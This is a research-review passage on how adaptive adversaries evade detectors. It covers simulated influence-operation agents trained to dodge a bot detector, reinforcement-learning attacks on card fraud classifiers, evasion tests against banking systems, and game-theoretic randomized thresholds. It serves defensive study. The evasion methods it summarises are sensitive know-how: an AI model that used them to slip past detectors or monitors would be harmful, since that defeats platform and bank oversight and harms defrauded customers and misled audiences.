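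IO-AI's largest gains came on the operations that the static detector handled worst. With the false-positive rate set at 10%, the static detector caught 42% of GRU accounts and IO-AI caught 73%. For the IRA's 2018 archive, the catch rate rose only from 90% to 94%. Tian and Rizoiu also tried to predict which operations a detector would miss by measuring how much each operation's behavior differed from that of the training accounts. Across 18 pairs of groups, detectors tended to transfer worse when the behavior differed more (a rank correlation of −0.58). But the GRU was the closest to the IRA of the groups they compared, and the static detector still missed GRU accounts most often.

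The paper's F1 scores and error rates are not very consistent with each other. The static detector's miss rate of 0.43 and false-positive rate of 0.12 would give an F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced test, but its reported F1 against agents from the three starting points was 0.28, 0.47 and 0.65. The two sets of figures probably used different thresholds or different mixes of agents, so they are better for ranking the detectors than for predicting how any of them would perform on a platform.

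### Attention and concealment

An influence operation needs an audience, but seeking one can expose the operation. Tian and Rizoiu measured how each goal changed an agent's survival and the reactions that the engagement model predicted for each post. Survival is roughly the share of an agent's accounts that a static detector never flagged. The table shows changes relative to a clone that never learned. The figures for reactions are approximate, and the figures for agents with both goals are calculated from the differences Tian and Rizoiu report.

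| Starting point | Goal: evasion | Goal: engagement | Goal: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Survival +17 points, reactions +3 | Survival −11 points, reactions +6 | Survival +5 points, reactions +8 |
| Engagement-trained | Survival +25 points, reactions +19 | Survival +2 points, reactions +45 | Survival +13 points, reactions +40 |
| Evasion-trained | Survival +32 points, reactions +3 | Survival −5 points, reactions +5 | Survival +29 points, reactions +14 |

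The agent predicted to get the most reactions retweeted about once a minute and chose highly emotional posts, while the clone waited about ten minutes between retweets and chose milder ones. Fast, emotional retweeting was also typical of the archived campaigns, so the static detector had learned to flag it. That detector's performance against agents trained for engagement alone rose from 0.73 to 0.92 during their training.

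Two of the three agents that pursued only engagement survived less often than the clone. The third, which had trained for engagement before the game, survived slightly more often than the clone despite gaining the most reactions, so seeking attention doesn't always make an account easier to catch than it was before. But each of the three survived less often than the agent that had the same starting point and pursued evasion, by 23 to 37 percentage points.

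The two goals conflict to the extent that the detector flags the behavior that attracts an audience. The evasion-trained agent that pursued both goals got about 11 more reactions per post than its evasion-only counterpart, and its survival was only three points lower. It had presumably found ways to attract attention that the detector did not treat as signs of an operation. A new detector could learn to flag those ways too if its training data included such campaigns.

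The conflict between evasion and engagement gives a defender some benefit even from accounts that escape detection. When the engagement-trained agent pursued evasion instead, its predicted gain fell from about 45 reactions per post to 19. An operation that posts slowly and calmly to avoid detection may therefore reach fewer people. A detector's miss rate does not measure this lost audience.

This benefit is smaller if an operation had little audience to lose. DiResta describes six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. The networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. The engagement figures in IO-AI are also a model's predictions, not real users' reactions to the agents' posts.

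### From the simulation to a platform

All of IO-AI's real accounts come from archives that Twitter released between 2018 and early 2021, and detectors tested on newer campaigns did worse when their training data was older. A static detector trained on campaigns through 2020 had an F1 of 0.74 on those from 2021, but only 0.55 when the 2020 campaigns were left out of its training data. IO-AI's F1 fell less, from 0.86 to 0.79, but if it were deployed at the end of 2026, its training data would be more than five years old.

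Influence operations have changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research platform and an Iranian one that planted articles under invented journalists' names and posted comments in bulk. A detector of posting behavior could examine the commenting accounts, but not an article in a real publication.

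IO-AI's agents are much simpler than these operators. They can't reply to other users, coordinate with one another, change the topic or move to another platform. Tian and Rizoiu also kept only campaigns in which at least 60% of the posts were in English. They did rule out the possibility that the detector merely recognized the language model that wrote the agents' posts. Removing the detector's text features changed the main results by at most two percentage points.

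The 100 rounds of the re-attack could understate a real operator's chances, since a well-funded operation could keep learning for years. They could also overstate them, because a simulated agent can lose any number of accounts without consequence, while a real operator loses followers with each account and may expose other accounts connected to it. Le and colleagues make this point about bots that work in groups.

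A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic suspensions. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an operation, the full detector would flag about 118 legitimate accounts for every operation account it caught. A platform could use the detector to choose which accounts to investigate first, then check their IP addresses, login patterns and device information. According to DiResta, these signals are available to platforms but not to outside researchers. Even these signals may show where a network operates but not who runs it.

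## Payment card fraud

Payment card fraud is the use of a card or its details without the holder's permission. It cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to an industry figure that *FraudBench* (2026) cites. The behavioral fingerprint is how the cardholder usually spends. A thief who has the card number still has to make payments that a detector will mistake for the owner's.

Unlike Tian and Rizoiu's simulated operators, a card thief has a limited supply of cards and can lose one with each failed attempt, so learning from a fraud detector can use up that supply.

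### How a bank scores a payment

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, describe the usual steps:

1. The system reads the payment's raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country.
2. It looks up earlier payments with the same card and at the same terminal (the merchant's point of sale) and calculates aggregated features from them, such as the number of payments in the past day.
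3. Rules written by people and a trained model both check the payment.
4. Investigators review the few payments that look most suspicious.

Suppose someone usually spends about €40 at a time, a few times a week, and the card is then used for four payments of €150 within an hour. The aggregated features are much stronger evidence of fraud than the amount alone, because many customers spend €150, but four payments in an hour is unusual for this card and each is nearly four times its average.

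Bank staff review only a small share of transactions. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a bank has enough staff to inspect about 1% of them.

### What limits a fraudster who learns

Someone attacking an image classifier can often test many versions of an image before using one. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a card thief can't test payments this way, because every test is a fraud that the bank scores. If the bank declines the payment, it may also block the card. The thief learns only whether the payment went through, not which feature caused a decline.

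The thief also can't see most of what the detector uses. The thief controls the amount, but the aggregated features depend on past payments that the thief normally doesn't know about. Even a thief who knew which aggregated values would pass might not be able to use them, since Carminati and colleagues note that there may be no real payment that produces them. Each fraud also becomes part of the card's history, so a series of frauds changes the aggregated features.

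Perfectly imitating the card owner's spending would rarely be worth the trouble, because the thief would be limited to the owner's usual purchases, mostly everyday goods such as groceries. But a thief has an advantage over someone who alters images, because the payment doesn't have to look natural to a person. No person will see it unless the automatic checks find it suspicious.

### What limits the bank

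A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder disputes it, which can take weeks. If nobody notices a fraud, it stays in the records as a legitimate payment. The labels that do arrive can also be wrong or out of date. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) write in *FraudFox* that some orders reported as fraud turn out to be legitimate, while others belong to a pattern that has already ended.

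Detectors must be retrained on recent payments because honest customers change too, for example when they buy a car or start earning more. But Carminati and colleagues warn that frauds the detector missed may enter the new training data as legitimate payments, which would make similar frauds easier in future.

The bank also loses money when it blocks honest customers. Mastercard's *Sharpening card fraud defenses in the age of risk* says that too much friction drives some of them to another bank's card. Visa's risk team reviews how a block would affect legitimate payments before it blocks suspected card testing across Visa's network, according to the company's spring 2025 *Biannual Threats Report*.

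Butler and colleagues calculate how much risk a business should accept. Their system, FraudFox, helps Amazon decide whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. Let v be the order's price and s the probability that it is fraudulent. Let m be the profit margin and d the loss from a missed fraud, both as shares of the price. Passing the order then earns vm(1 − s) − vds on average. Investigating it costs c for the investigator's time, plus f in lost goodwill if the customer is honest, or c + f(1 − s) on average. Passing is the better choice when

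s < (vm + f + c) / (v(m + d) + f).

Suppose the profit margin is 10%, a missed fraud costs 90% of the price, an investigation costs $5 and annoying an honest customer costs $20. Amazon should accept a $50 order unless the probability of fraud is at least 43%. The limit falls to 14% for a $500 order and 10% for a $5,000 one. A seller that follows this rule will knowingly let some frauds through, so its miss rate is a poor measure of how well the detector works. Under this rule, a fraudster who wants to steal more per order has to look more like an honest customer.

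### A learner against two models

Few researchers had attacked fraud detectors when *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) reviewed the field. Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA to test how well such detectors resist a fraudster who starts with no data and learns only from accepted and declined payments.

One study divides a payment's features into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster knows but can't change, and those the fraudster can't see. For each attempt, a reinforcement learning program reads the known features and chooses values for the controllable ones. The program earns 1 point if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't.

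The main test used synthetic payments from a program that simulates customers and terminals and inserts frauds according to set patterns. Lunghi and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on these payments. They paired each model with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. On ordinary test data, both models had an accuracy of 0.89, and they caught 82% and 81% of frauds.

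The table shows the average share of fraudulent payments that went through.

| Histories the fraudster could neither see nor change | Random forest, first 300 attempts | Random forest, all 4,000 | Neural network, first 300 attempts | Neural network, all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Terminal's | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Card's | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
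| Both | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

These averages include the early failures, so they understate how successful the program eventually became. When it controlled every feature, it averaged 0.37 over its first 1,000 attempts against the random forest. Its average over all 4,000 was 0.75, so it must have succeeded in about 88% of the last 3,000.

The first row is unrealistic because a thief can't change a card's transaction history. The case with both histories hidden is closer to a real theft. In that case, the random forest accepted about 29% of the last 3,000 attempts and the neural network accepted about 98%.

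The difference matters even more if the fraudster loses a card with each decline. Against the random forest with hidden histories, the program lost 2,880 cards to get 1,120 payments accepted, or about 2.6 cards per accepted payment. Against the neural network, it lost only 120 cards and got 3,880 payments accepted. If a stolen card costs $20, each accepted payment costs about $51 in lost cards in the first case and about 60 cents in the second.

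### Why equal accuracy hid a large difference

The accuracy test measured how well each model recognized frauds that followed the simulator's patterns, but not what would happen if a fraudster changed the controllable features to values that the simulated frauds rarely had.

Suppose one model flags a payment when the risk score for its history is at least 4. A second model adds the risk scores for history and amount and flags a total of at least 5. A typical honest payment scores 1 for history and 1 for amount, and a typical fraud scores 6 and 1, so both models classify both payments correctly. If the fraudster finds an amount with a risk score of −3, the total falls to 3 and the second model accepts the fraud, while the first still flags it.

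A neural network can behave like the second model because it adds up weighted inputs, so an input that suggests a legitimate payment can cancel one that suggests fraud. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and changing the amount doesn't change the result of a test on history. This probably explains the gap, though Lunghi and colleagues did not test it. They note only that earlier research also found random forests more robust than neural networks.

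Another of their tests fits this explanation. On an easy artificial dataset, both models classified every ordinary case correctly. When the program controlled a quarter of the features, its success rate over 4,000 attempts averaged 3% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network.

Random forests are not always this robust. Lunghi and colleagues also used about 250,000 real card payments from 2013. The dataset disguises what the features mean, so they chose at random which ones the fraudster could control. With a quarter of the features controllable, average success against the random forest rose from 0.46 to between 0.64 and 0.69. With half of them controllable, it reached about 0.9. A detector's robustness probably depends on how much its decision relies on features the fraudster can't change, and only indirectly on the choice of model.

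On the synthetic data, hiding the card and terminal histories from the program mattered less than preventing it from changing them. When it couldn't change them, its results against the random forest were the same whether or not it could see them. In the simulator, a customer's or terminal's history is little help in predicting which amount will pass. The terminal's history gave the random forest more protection than the card's. But a criminal who runs the merchant can also shape the terminal's history, and Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes fraudulent merchants that pass basic compliance checks and process payments.

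The random forest with hidden histories is evidence against the weak claim that a static detector fails against an adversary with feedback. Without updates, it still blocked about 71% of the last 3,000 attempts, compared with 76% of the first 300. The attacking program might have done better with other settings, since Lunghi and colleagues used the same ones throughout. However, a second method that imitated honest payments succeeded no more often, at 26%.

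The experiment was also much simpler than the conditions a real bank faces. Half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, and the random forest's reported precision and catch rate imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. If 1 payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, only about 2% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent. A bank would have to set a stricter threshold, which would let more fraud through, so the fraudster's success rate of 0.28 is probably too low for a real system. The experiment left out delayed feedback and limits on how often someone can attempt a payment, both of which would slow the fraudster. Retraining the model during the attack would also slow the fraudster, but Lunghi and colleagues warn that updates may come too late to stop a fast attack.

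They are now studying classifiers that rely mainly on features the attacker can't see or control. Such a classifier would lose some of the information in transaction amounts and other features the attacker can control, so it might catch fewer of the many fraudsters who don't try to hide.

### BankSealer and better-informed attackers

BankSealer ranks online bank transactions by risk so that analysts can check the most suspicious first. It builds a profile of each customer's habits and compares new transactions with that profile. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tested BankSealer on transfers from a large Italian bank. The attacker in these tests knew how BankSealer worked, had the victim's entire transaction history and could estimate the system's settings.

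Among customers with enough history for a good profile, 81% of a mix of ordinary frauds ranked in the most suspicious 1% of transfers. When the attacker disguised a small number of frauds as the customer's own transfers, at most 20% ranked that high. All of the disguised frauds were still in the top 5%, although the attacker had aimed for much lower positions. When the test included customers with little history, the bank had to inspect the top 11%, or about 8,000 transfers, to find every fraud.

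The disguise therefore made the frauds harder to find, but they still looked unusual. Individual profiles also add to the attacker's work, because a transaction that looks normal for one customer may stand out for another.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues then tested attackers who knew less about the detector. The least informed attacker trained a surrogate on older data from the same bank and carried out only the frauds that the surrogate classified as legitimate. This attacker still needed a month of the victim's transactions and the ability to send money as the victim, which in practice means controlling the victim's account. The table shows the range of results for three patterns of theft. The last column gives the share of victims for whom the bank would have noticed the attack.

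| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Disguised frauds missed | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Model trained with analysts' feedback | 89.7% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 46.2% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 11.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

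BankSealer's result is weak evidence about evasion, because with the settings the bank's analysts had chosen, it also missed most ordinary frauds. The random forest again did better than the neural network. It missed most individual frauds, but the attacker made several against each victim, and the bank needed to catch only one to notice the attack. If each fraud had an independent 63% chance of passing, a series of ten would all pass only about 1% of the time.

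Knowing the detector's features, or having its training data, did not help the attacker much. An attacker with an exact copy of the detector evaded all six detectors, but had to give up the planned frauds that the copy rejected. These were 61% to 69% of the planned frauds against the random forest, and at most about 3% against logistic regression. In the most costly pattern, the attacker stole €7.7 million from customers protected by the random forest and €23.2 million from those protected by logistic regression. Neither detector caught any of the attempted frauds, but the random forest still prevented about two thirds of the loss.

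These experiments used real legitimate transactions but synthetic frauds, and nobody retrained the detectors during the attacks. Carminati and colleagues did not compare how many honest customers each detector would have wrongly flagged. They consider the attack hard to carry out in practice, because banks guard their data closely and a failed attempt can lead to prosecution.

### How real fraudsters adapt

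Many real fraudsters seem to adapt much less than these simulated ones. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters did not appear to consider the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new card.

Fraudsters do respond to thresholds, however. Butler and colleagues write that they probe Amazon's defenses for holes, and that frauds can then gather just below the boundary between orders the system passes and orders it investigates. When FraudFox updates, it gives more weight to past orders near this boundary. The weight is βe^(−αD), where D is an order's distance from the boundary and α and β are settings. FraudFox also gives more weight to recent orders. One reason to use random thresholds, the subject of the next section, is that hiding just below a boundary is harder when its position is unpredictable.

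Visa describes criminals responding similarly to limits on how often someone can try a payment. In an enumeration attack, criminals test large numbers of possible card details to find valid ones. Visa's 2025 report says they spread these tests across merchants around the world so that no single merchant sees enough attempts to trigger its limit. Visa instead looks for patterns across its whole network, where the attempts are visible together.

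There is little evidence on how fast fraudsters adapt. In *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (American Banker, 2026), a Visa risk executive said fraudsters can "test, adapt and refine tactics in near real time," but this is a company's description, not a measurement. Some criminals deliberately wait. Visa's 2025 report linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts in card data from two criminal marketplaces to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. A bank that watches for fraud soon after an attack may have stopped looking by then.

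Defenders' updates often take days or weeks. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk system for online shopping that starts retraining when its main performance measure, averaged over seven days, falls by 5%. After one trigger, performance took about seven more days to recover. Either ordinary drift or adaptation by fraudsters could have caused the drop. Still, a fraudster who can test new tactics within hours effectively faces a static detector between updates. FRAUD-RLA's 4,000 attempts would fit into a week at about 570 a day, though limits on frequency would make that pace hard to sustain.

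Visa's figures suggest that defenses against enumeration are improving. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that losses from enumeration were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. In November, Visa (2026) reported that enumeration had risen by 35% in a year while losses from it had fallen by 21.4%, or about 42% less loss per attempt. The per-attempt figure is rough because criminals may use card details long after testing them. Visa also sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in showing that it works.

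According to Visa's spring report, attackers have shifted from payment systems to people, and scams are now the fastest-growing type of consumer fraud. Visa identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams in the second half of 2025. In many of these, the criminal persuades the cardholder to make the payment. The cardholder uses their own device and can pass strong customer authentication, the identity checks described in a later section. Because the criminal doesn't have to imitate the cardholder, a detector that compares behavior with the cardholder's habits has far fewer signs of fraud to find, mainly an unfamiliar recipient or an unusual amount. Lower card fraud losses can make a detector look better than it is if some of the criminals it stopped are now running scams.

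## A game between attacker and detector, solved with numbers

Both sides want to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it and a defender who knows the next attack can block it. Dritsoula and colleagues model this contest as a game, and a small version can be solved by hand.

### The payoffs

The defender faces one visitor at a time. With probability p the visitor is an attacker, and otherwise a normal user who ignores the detector. An attacker chooses an attack v and receives its reward R(v) whether or not the defender flags it, but a flagged attacker also loses c_d, which leaves a payoff of R(v) − c_d. The loss c_d represents future attacks that are no longer possible, for example because the attacker has lost an account.

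The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays c_fa for each normal user it flags. There are (1 − p)/p normal users for every attacker, so with a false-positive rate of a, the defender's payoff per attacker is

−(attacker's payoff) − w × a, where w = c_fa(1 − p)/p.

Dritsoula and colleagues give a malicious app as an example that fits these payoffs, because it has already earned money from its users by the time a store removes it. They say the model does not fit spam, because a filtered email earns the spammer nothing.

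In this example, a program copies pages from a website at one of four speeds, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Normal visitors browse at these speeds 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. If the site bans the program's account, the program keeps the pages it has copied, but its payoff drops by 5. The false-alarm weight w is 8, which would be about right if 1 visitor in 1,000 were an attacker and each false alarm carried a penalty of 0.008.

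### Why a fixed threshold can be exploited

The table shows what happens when the site flags every visitor at or above a fixed speed and the attacker learns that speed.

| Fixed threshold | Normal users flagged | Attacker's best speed | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 4 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 5% | 3 | 3 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 2 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | −5.0 |
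| 1 | 100% | 4 | −1 | −7.0 |

The best fixed threshold is 4, with a payoff of −3.4. But once the attacker settles on speed 3, the defender does better by lowering the threshold to 3, and the attacker then does better by slowing to 2. No row of the table is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Dritsoula and colleagues find that most cases of interest have no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed choice. In one exception, the reward is so much larger than the penalty for being caught that the attacker uses the strongest attack every time, even though the defender always catches it.

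### The equilibrium

With four speeds, there are 16 possible rules for which ones to flag, such as flagging only speeds 1 and 3. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are five here. At equilibrium, an attack with a higher reward is at least as likely to be flagged as one with a lower reward, and choosing randomly among thresholds can produce any detection probabilities with that property. A standard classifier such as logistic regression ignores how much each behavior is worth to the attacker, so its boundary may have the wrong shape for this game even if it is well trained.

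The defender chooses probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between speeds. Each step up in speed adds 1 to the reward, so it must also add 1 to the expected penalty. Since the penalty for being caught is 5, the detection probability has to rise by 1/5 at each step. The defender therefore uses thresholds 2, 3 and 4 with a probability of 20% each, and flags nobody the remaining 40% of the time.

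The attacker's probabilities for speeds 2, 3 and 4 make the defender indifferent between flagging and not flagging each one. By flagging a speed, the defender gains 5 times the share of attacks at that speed and loses 8 times the share of normal users there. These are equal when the attacker uses the speed 1.6 times (8/5) as often as normal users do, which gives 8% for speed 4, 24% for speed 3 and 48% for speed 2. Speed 1 gets the remaining 20%, which is less than 1.6 times its share among normal users, so flagging it is never worthwhile.

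| Speed | Normal users | Attacker | Chance of a flag | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 48% | 20% | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 15% | 24% | 40% | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 60% | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The last column shows that the attacker has no reason to prefer one speed to another. The check on the defender's side starts from the attacker's average reward of 2.2. A defender who flagged nobody would have a payoff of −2.2. Each threshold adds a gain from catching attacks and subtracts a penalty for false alarms.

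| Threshold | Attacks caught | Gain | Normal users flagged | Cost | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.4 | 5% | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.6 | 20% | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 4.0 | 50% | 4.0 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 8.0 | −5.2 |

The four choices in the defender's mix give it the same payoff, and the fifth gives it a lower one. Flagging nobody does as well as any threshold in this table, but only while the attacker keeps to the equilibrium mix. If the defender stopped flagging, the attacker would soon switch to speed 4, and the defender's payoff would be −4.

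### A low catch rate that still works

At equilibrium the detector cuts the attacker's payoff from 4 to 1, even though it catches only 24% of attacks and flags 15% of normal users, which is hardly better than guessing. Its owner's payoff is −2.2, compared with −3.4 for the best fixed threshold. A fixed threshold of 2 also holds the attacker's payoff to 1, but it flags half of all normal users.

The benefit comes mostly from attacks that the attacker no longer makes. Without a detector, every attack would be at speed 4. With the random thresholds, only 8% are. (The detector does depend on false alarms being cheap. If 1 visitor in 1,000 is an attacker, it flags about 620 normal users for each attacker it catches, so a flag would have to lead to something mild, such as a check that a person passes easily.)

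The strong claim, that the catch rate eventually falls to the false-positive rate, is false in this game. The attacker uses the three faster speeds in the same proportions as normal users but uses the slowest speed much less than they do, so the catch rate stays above the false-positive rate. If the attacker copied normal users exactly, flagging any speed would do the defender more harm than good, so the defender would stop flagging. The attacker would then want to go faster, so full imitation isn't an equilibrium.

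Changing one number at a time shows how poorly the catch rate measures success.

| Change | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 15% | 1 | −2.2 |
| Being caught costs 2.5, not 5 | 32% | 10% | 2 | −2.8 |
| Attackers half as common (w = 16) | 16% | 5% | 2 | −2.8 |

When accounts become cheaper to replace, the detector catches a larger share of attacks, but the attacker's payoff still doubles. When attackers become rarer, false alarms matter more relative to the attacks that flagging might prevent, so the defender flags less and the remaining attackers do better. Small changes in w may not affect the attacker. Any w between 5 and 10 leads to the same thresholds and the same attacker's payoff of 1. Dritsoula and colleagues find the same staircase pattern in a larger example and conclude that an attacker needs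 only a rough idea of how much false alarms hurt the defender.

### Why the attacker can't learn to do better

An attacker who studied this detector for years would learn that it flags the four speeds 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. Knowing this doesn't help the attacker, because every speed has an expected payoff of 1. Any sequence of speeds also has an expected payoff of 1 per attack, even if the attacker chooses each speed based on which earlier attacks succeeded, as long as the defender draws a fresh threshold each time. A single attack at speed 4 brings either 4 or −1, so results vary in the short run, but the long-run average is still 1.

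The detector is static in the sense that the defender never updates these probabilities, and it withstands an adversary with unlimited feedback. This isn't a counterexample to the weak claim, which leaves out randomized detectors. Dritsoula and colleagues also show that the defender's expected payoff can't fall below its equilibrium value whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker isn't strategic and is just running an old script.

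The guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses before learning the threshold. Suppose the site drew one threshold at random each morning and the attacker could find it with a few harmless tests. The attacker would earn 1, 2 or 3 on days with a threshold of 2, 3 or 4, and 4 on days without one, for an average of 2.8. The defender's payoff would be −4.0, worse than with the best fixed threshold. Randomly moving the boundary in Amazon's FraudFox would likewise help little if the boundary stayed in place long enough for fraudsters to find it again.

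Dritsoula and colleagues assume that both players know the rewards and how normal users behave. Errors in the rewards directly weaken the guarantee. If the fastest speed is actually worth 6, perhaps because the copied pages have a buyer the site doesn't know about, the attacker can use it every time and earn 6 − 3 = 3.

A new kind of attack has the same effect. Suppose the attacker finds a way to copy pages at speed 3 that looks to the detector like speed 1. The detector never flags speed 1, so the attacker again earns 3. DarkAgent got past FP-Agent in roughly this way. The equilibrium covers every way of choosing among the four listed attacks, but it does not cover a fifth. In most of the cases so far, attackers succeeded by finding something the detector's designers had not listed.

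Mistakes about how normal users behave affect the defender more than the attacker. If the shares of normal users at the four speeds were really 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the same thresholds would still keep the attacker's payoff at 1, but they would flag 20% of normal users instead of 15%, and the defender's payoff would be −2.6.

How much flagging the defender needs depends on the assumption that a caught attacker keeps the reward. A declined card payment, for example, usually brings the thief nothing. If the attacker in the example lost the reward as well as the 5, the original thresholds would hold the payoffs at speeds 2, 3 and 4 to 0.6, −0.2 and −1.4. The ceiling would still hold, but the thresholds would be stricter than necessary and so no longer part of an equilibrium. Detection probabilities of about 14%, 25% and 33% would be enough to keep the attacker at 1, and would flag only 9.7%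 of normal users.

### What a secret feature is worth

Defenders often know something about their detector that attackers don't. Dritsoula and colleagues calculated the value of such a secret for a network with one especially valuable server. An attacker chooses whether to access the server zero, one or two times, and whether to search the rest of the network in a way that makes many connections fail or few. The search with many failures is more rewarding, but normal users rarely have so many. They compared four situations:

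1. The detector uses only the number of visits to the server, and the attacker knows this.
2. The defender adds failed connections as a second feature, and the attacker doesn't know.
3. The attacker finds out, but the defender hasn't yet adjusted.
4. Both sides know about both features and play the new equilibrium.

The defender's payoff rises in the second situation and falls in the third. In the fourth it is higher than in the first, but the attacker's response has removed much of the benefit. A defender deciding whether to pay for a new sensor should therefore compare the first and fourth situations. The gain in the second lasts only while the sensor is secret, and a test on old attacks would measure that gain.

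### When both sides learn

So far the players have known the equilibrium in advance. In practice each side usually reacts to what the other has been doing. The simplest approach is to choose the best reply to the opponent's latest move, which in the example leads to an endless cycle. With no threshold, the attacker uses speed 4. The defender sets a threshold of 4, and the attacker slows down to 3. The defender lowers the threshold to 3 and then to 2, and the attacker slows down each time, ending at speed 1. Catching attacks at speed 1 would mean flagging everyone, so the defender removes the threshold, and the attacker returns to speed 4.

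The defender's payoff depends on who reacts faster. When the attacker has adjusted and the defender hasn't, the payoff is one of the first four in the table of fixed thresholds, which average −4.0. When the defender has just adjusted and the attacker hasn't, the payoffs average −0.25. A defender who keeps adjusting the threshold in response to the attacker does better than the random thresholds only if the attacker lags at least about 48% of the time. If the attacker lags less than about 16% of the time, the defender would do better to keep the threshold fixed at 4. A bank that retrains more slowly than fraudsters change tactics may well be in that position.

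More cautious learners keep track of how all their options have done, not just the latest. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe one such method, known as multiplicative weights:

1. The learner gives every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, it picks an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, it works out what each option would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
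4. It multiplies each weight by b raised to the power of that loss, where b is a setting slightly below 1, so options that did badly lose more weight.

The measure of success is regret, the difference between the learner's average loss and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. With n options and T rounds, Freund and Schapire prove that a suitable b keeps the regret below

√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T.

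The result holds against any opponent, even one that knows the learner's current probabilities. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) gives a later version of the analysis and proves that a variant of the algorithm is optimal in a very strong sense.

In the example, the defender has five options, and its losses range from −0.6 to 7, a span of 7.6. After about 150 rounds, the bound guarantees an average payoff of at least −3.4, which is what the best fixed threshold gets. After 10,000 rounds, it guarantees at least −2.34, close to the equilibrium value of −2.2. The defender may do much better against an attacker who plays badly.

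This defender doesn't need to know the rewards or how normal users behave beforehand, which removes two of the assumptions behind the equilibrium. But after each round it needs to find out how every threshold would have done, and that requires knowing which visitors were attackers. A bank may learn that weeks later or never. The guarantee also compares the learner only with its own five thresholds. If a new attack looks like speed 1, every useful threshold misses it, and the learner can have almost no regret while the attacker gets the new attack's full value.

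### Averages that settle and play that doesn't

Freund and Schapire's guarantee of finding an equilibrium applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The example isn't zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts the defender without helping the attacker. But Dritsoula and colleagues point out that the defender's loss from false alarms doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of attack. Adding that loss to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's preferences, so the guarantee applies.

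In such a game, if one side uses multiplicative weights and the other always plays its best reply, both sides' average strategies approach equilibrium. The defender's thresholds, averaged over many rounds, would come close to the 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% calculated above.

Actual play can differ greatly from its average. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a broad family of learning methods that includes multiplicative weights, in an idealized form where both players adjust continuously. They prove that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely many times.

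The proof tracks the differences in accumulated payoff between each player's options. As the players learn, a set of possible starting points in these differences moves but keeps its volume, so it never shrinks towards a single outcome. A second quantity, somewhat like a distance from the equilibrium, stays constant during play. The players therefore circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it or drifting away.

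The worked example is slightly different, because its equilibrium never uses a threshold of 1. For games like this, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that players gradually abandon the options the equilibrium doesn't use, then keep cycling among the rest. Play settles down completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither side randomizes in it. Faster learning doesn't stop the cycling, since their continuous learners cycle even though they reduce regret faster than step-by-step learners can in the worst case.

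These results come from small tables of options, and neural networks may behave differently. But the results suggest a reason to distrust a detector's score at any one moment of co-evolution. A detector that catches nearly everything today may be at a favorable point in a cycle, and attackers may next turn to the attacks it no longer guards against. A defender can get closer to the average by keeping old versions of the detector and choosing among them at random. Tian and Rizoiu train against earlier opponents as well as the latest one for a similar purpose.

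### Inspectors with limited visits

Random checking is older than machine learning. Inspection games came out of arms control in the 1960s, and researchers have since applied them to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes two features that set these games apart from ordinary statistics: the party under inspection can manipulate the data, and the inspector can make only a limited number of checks.

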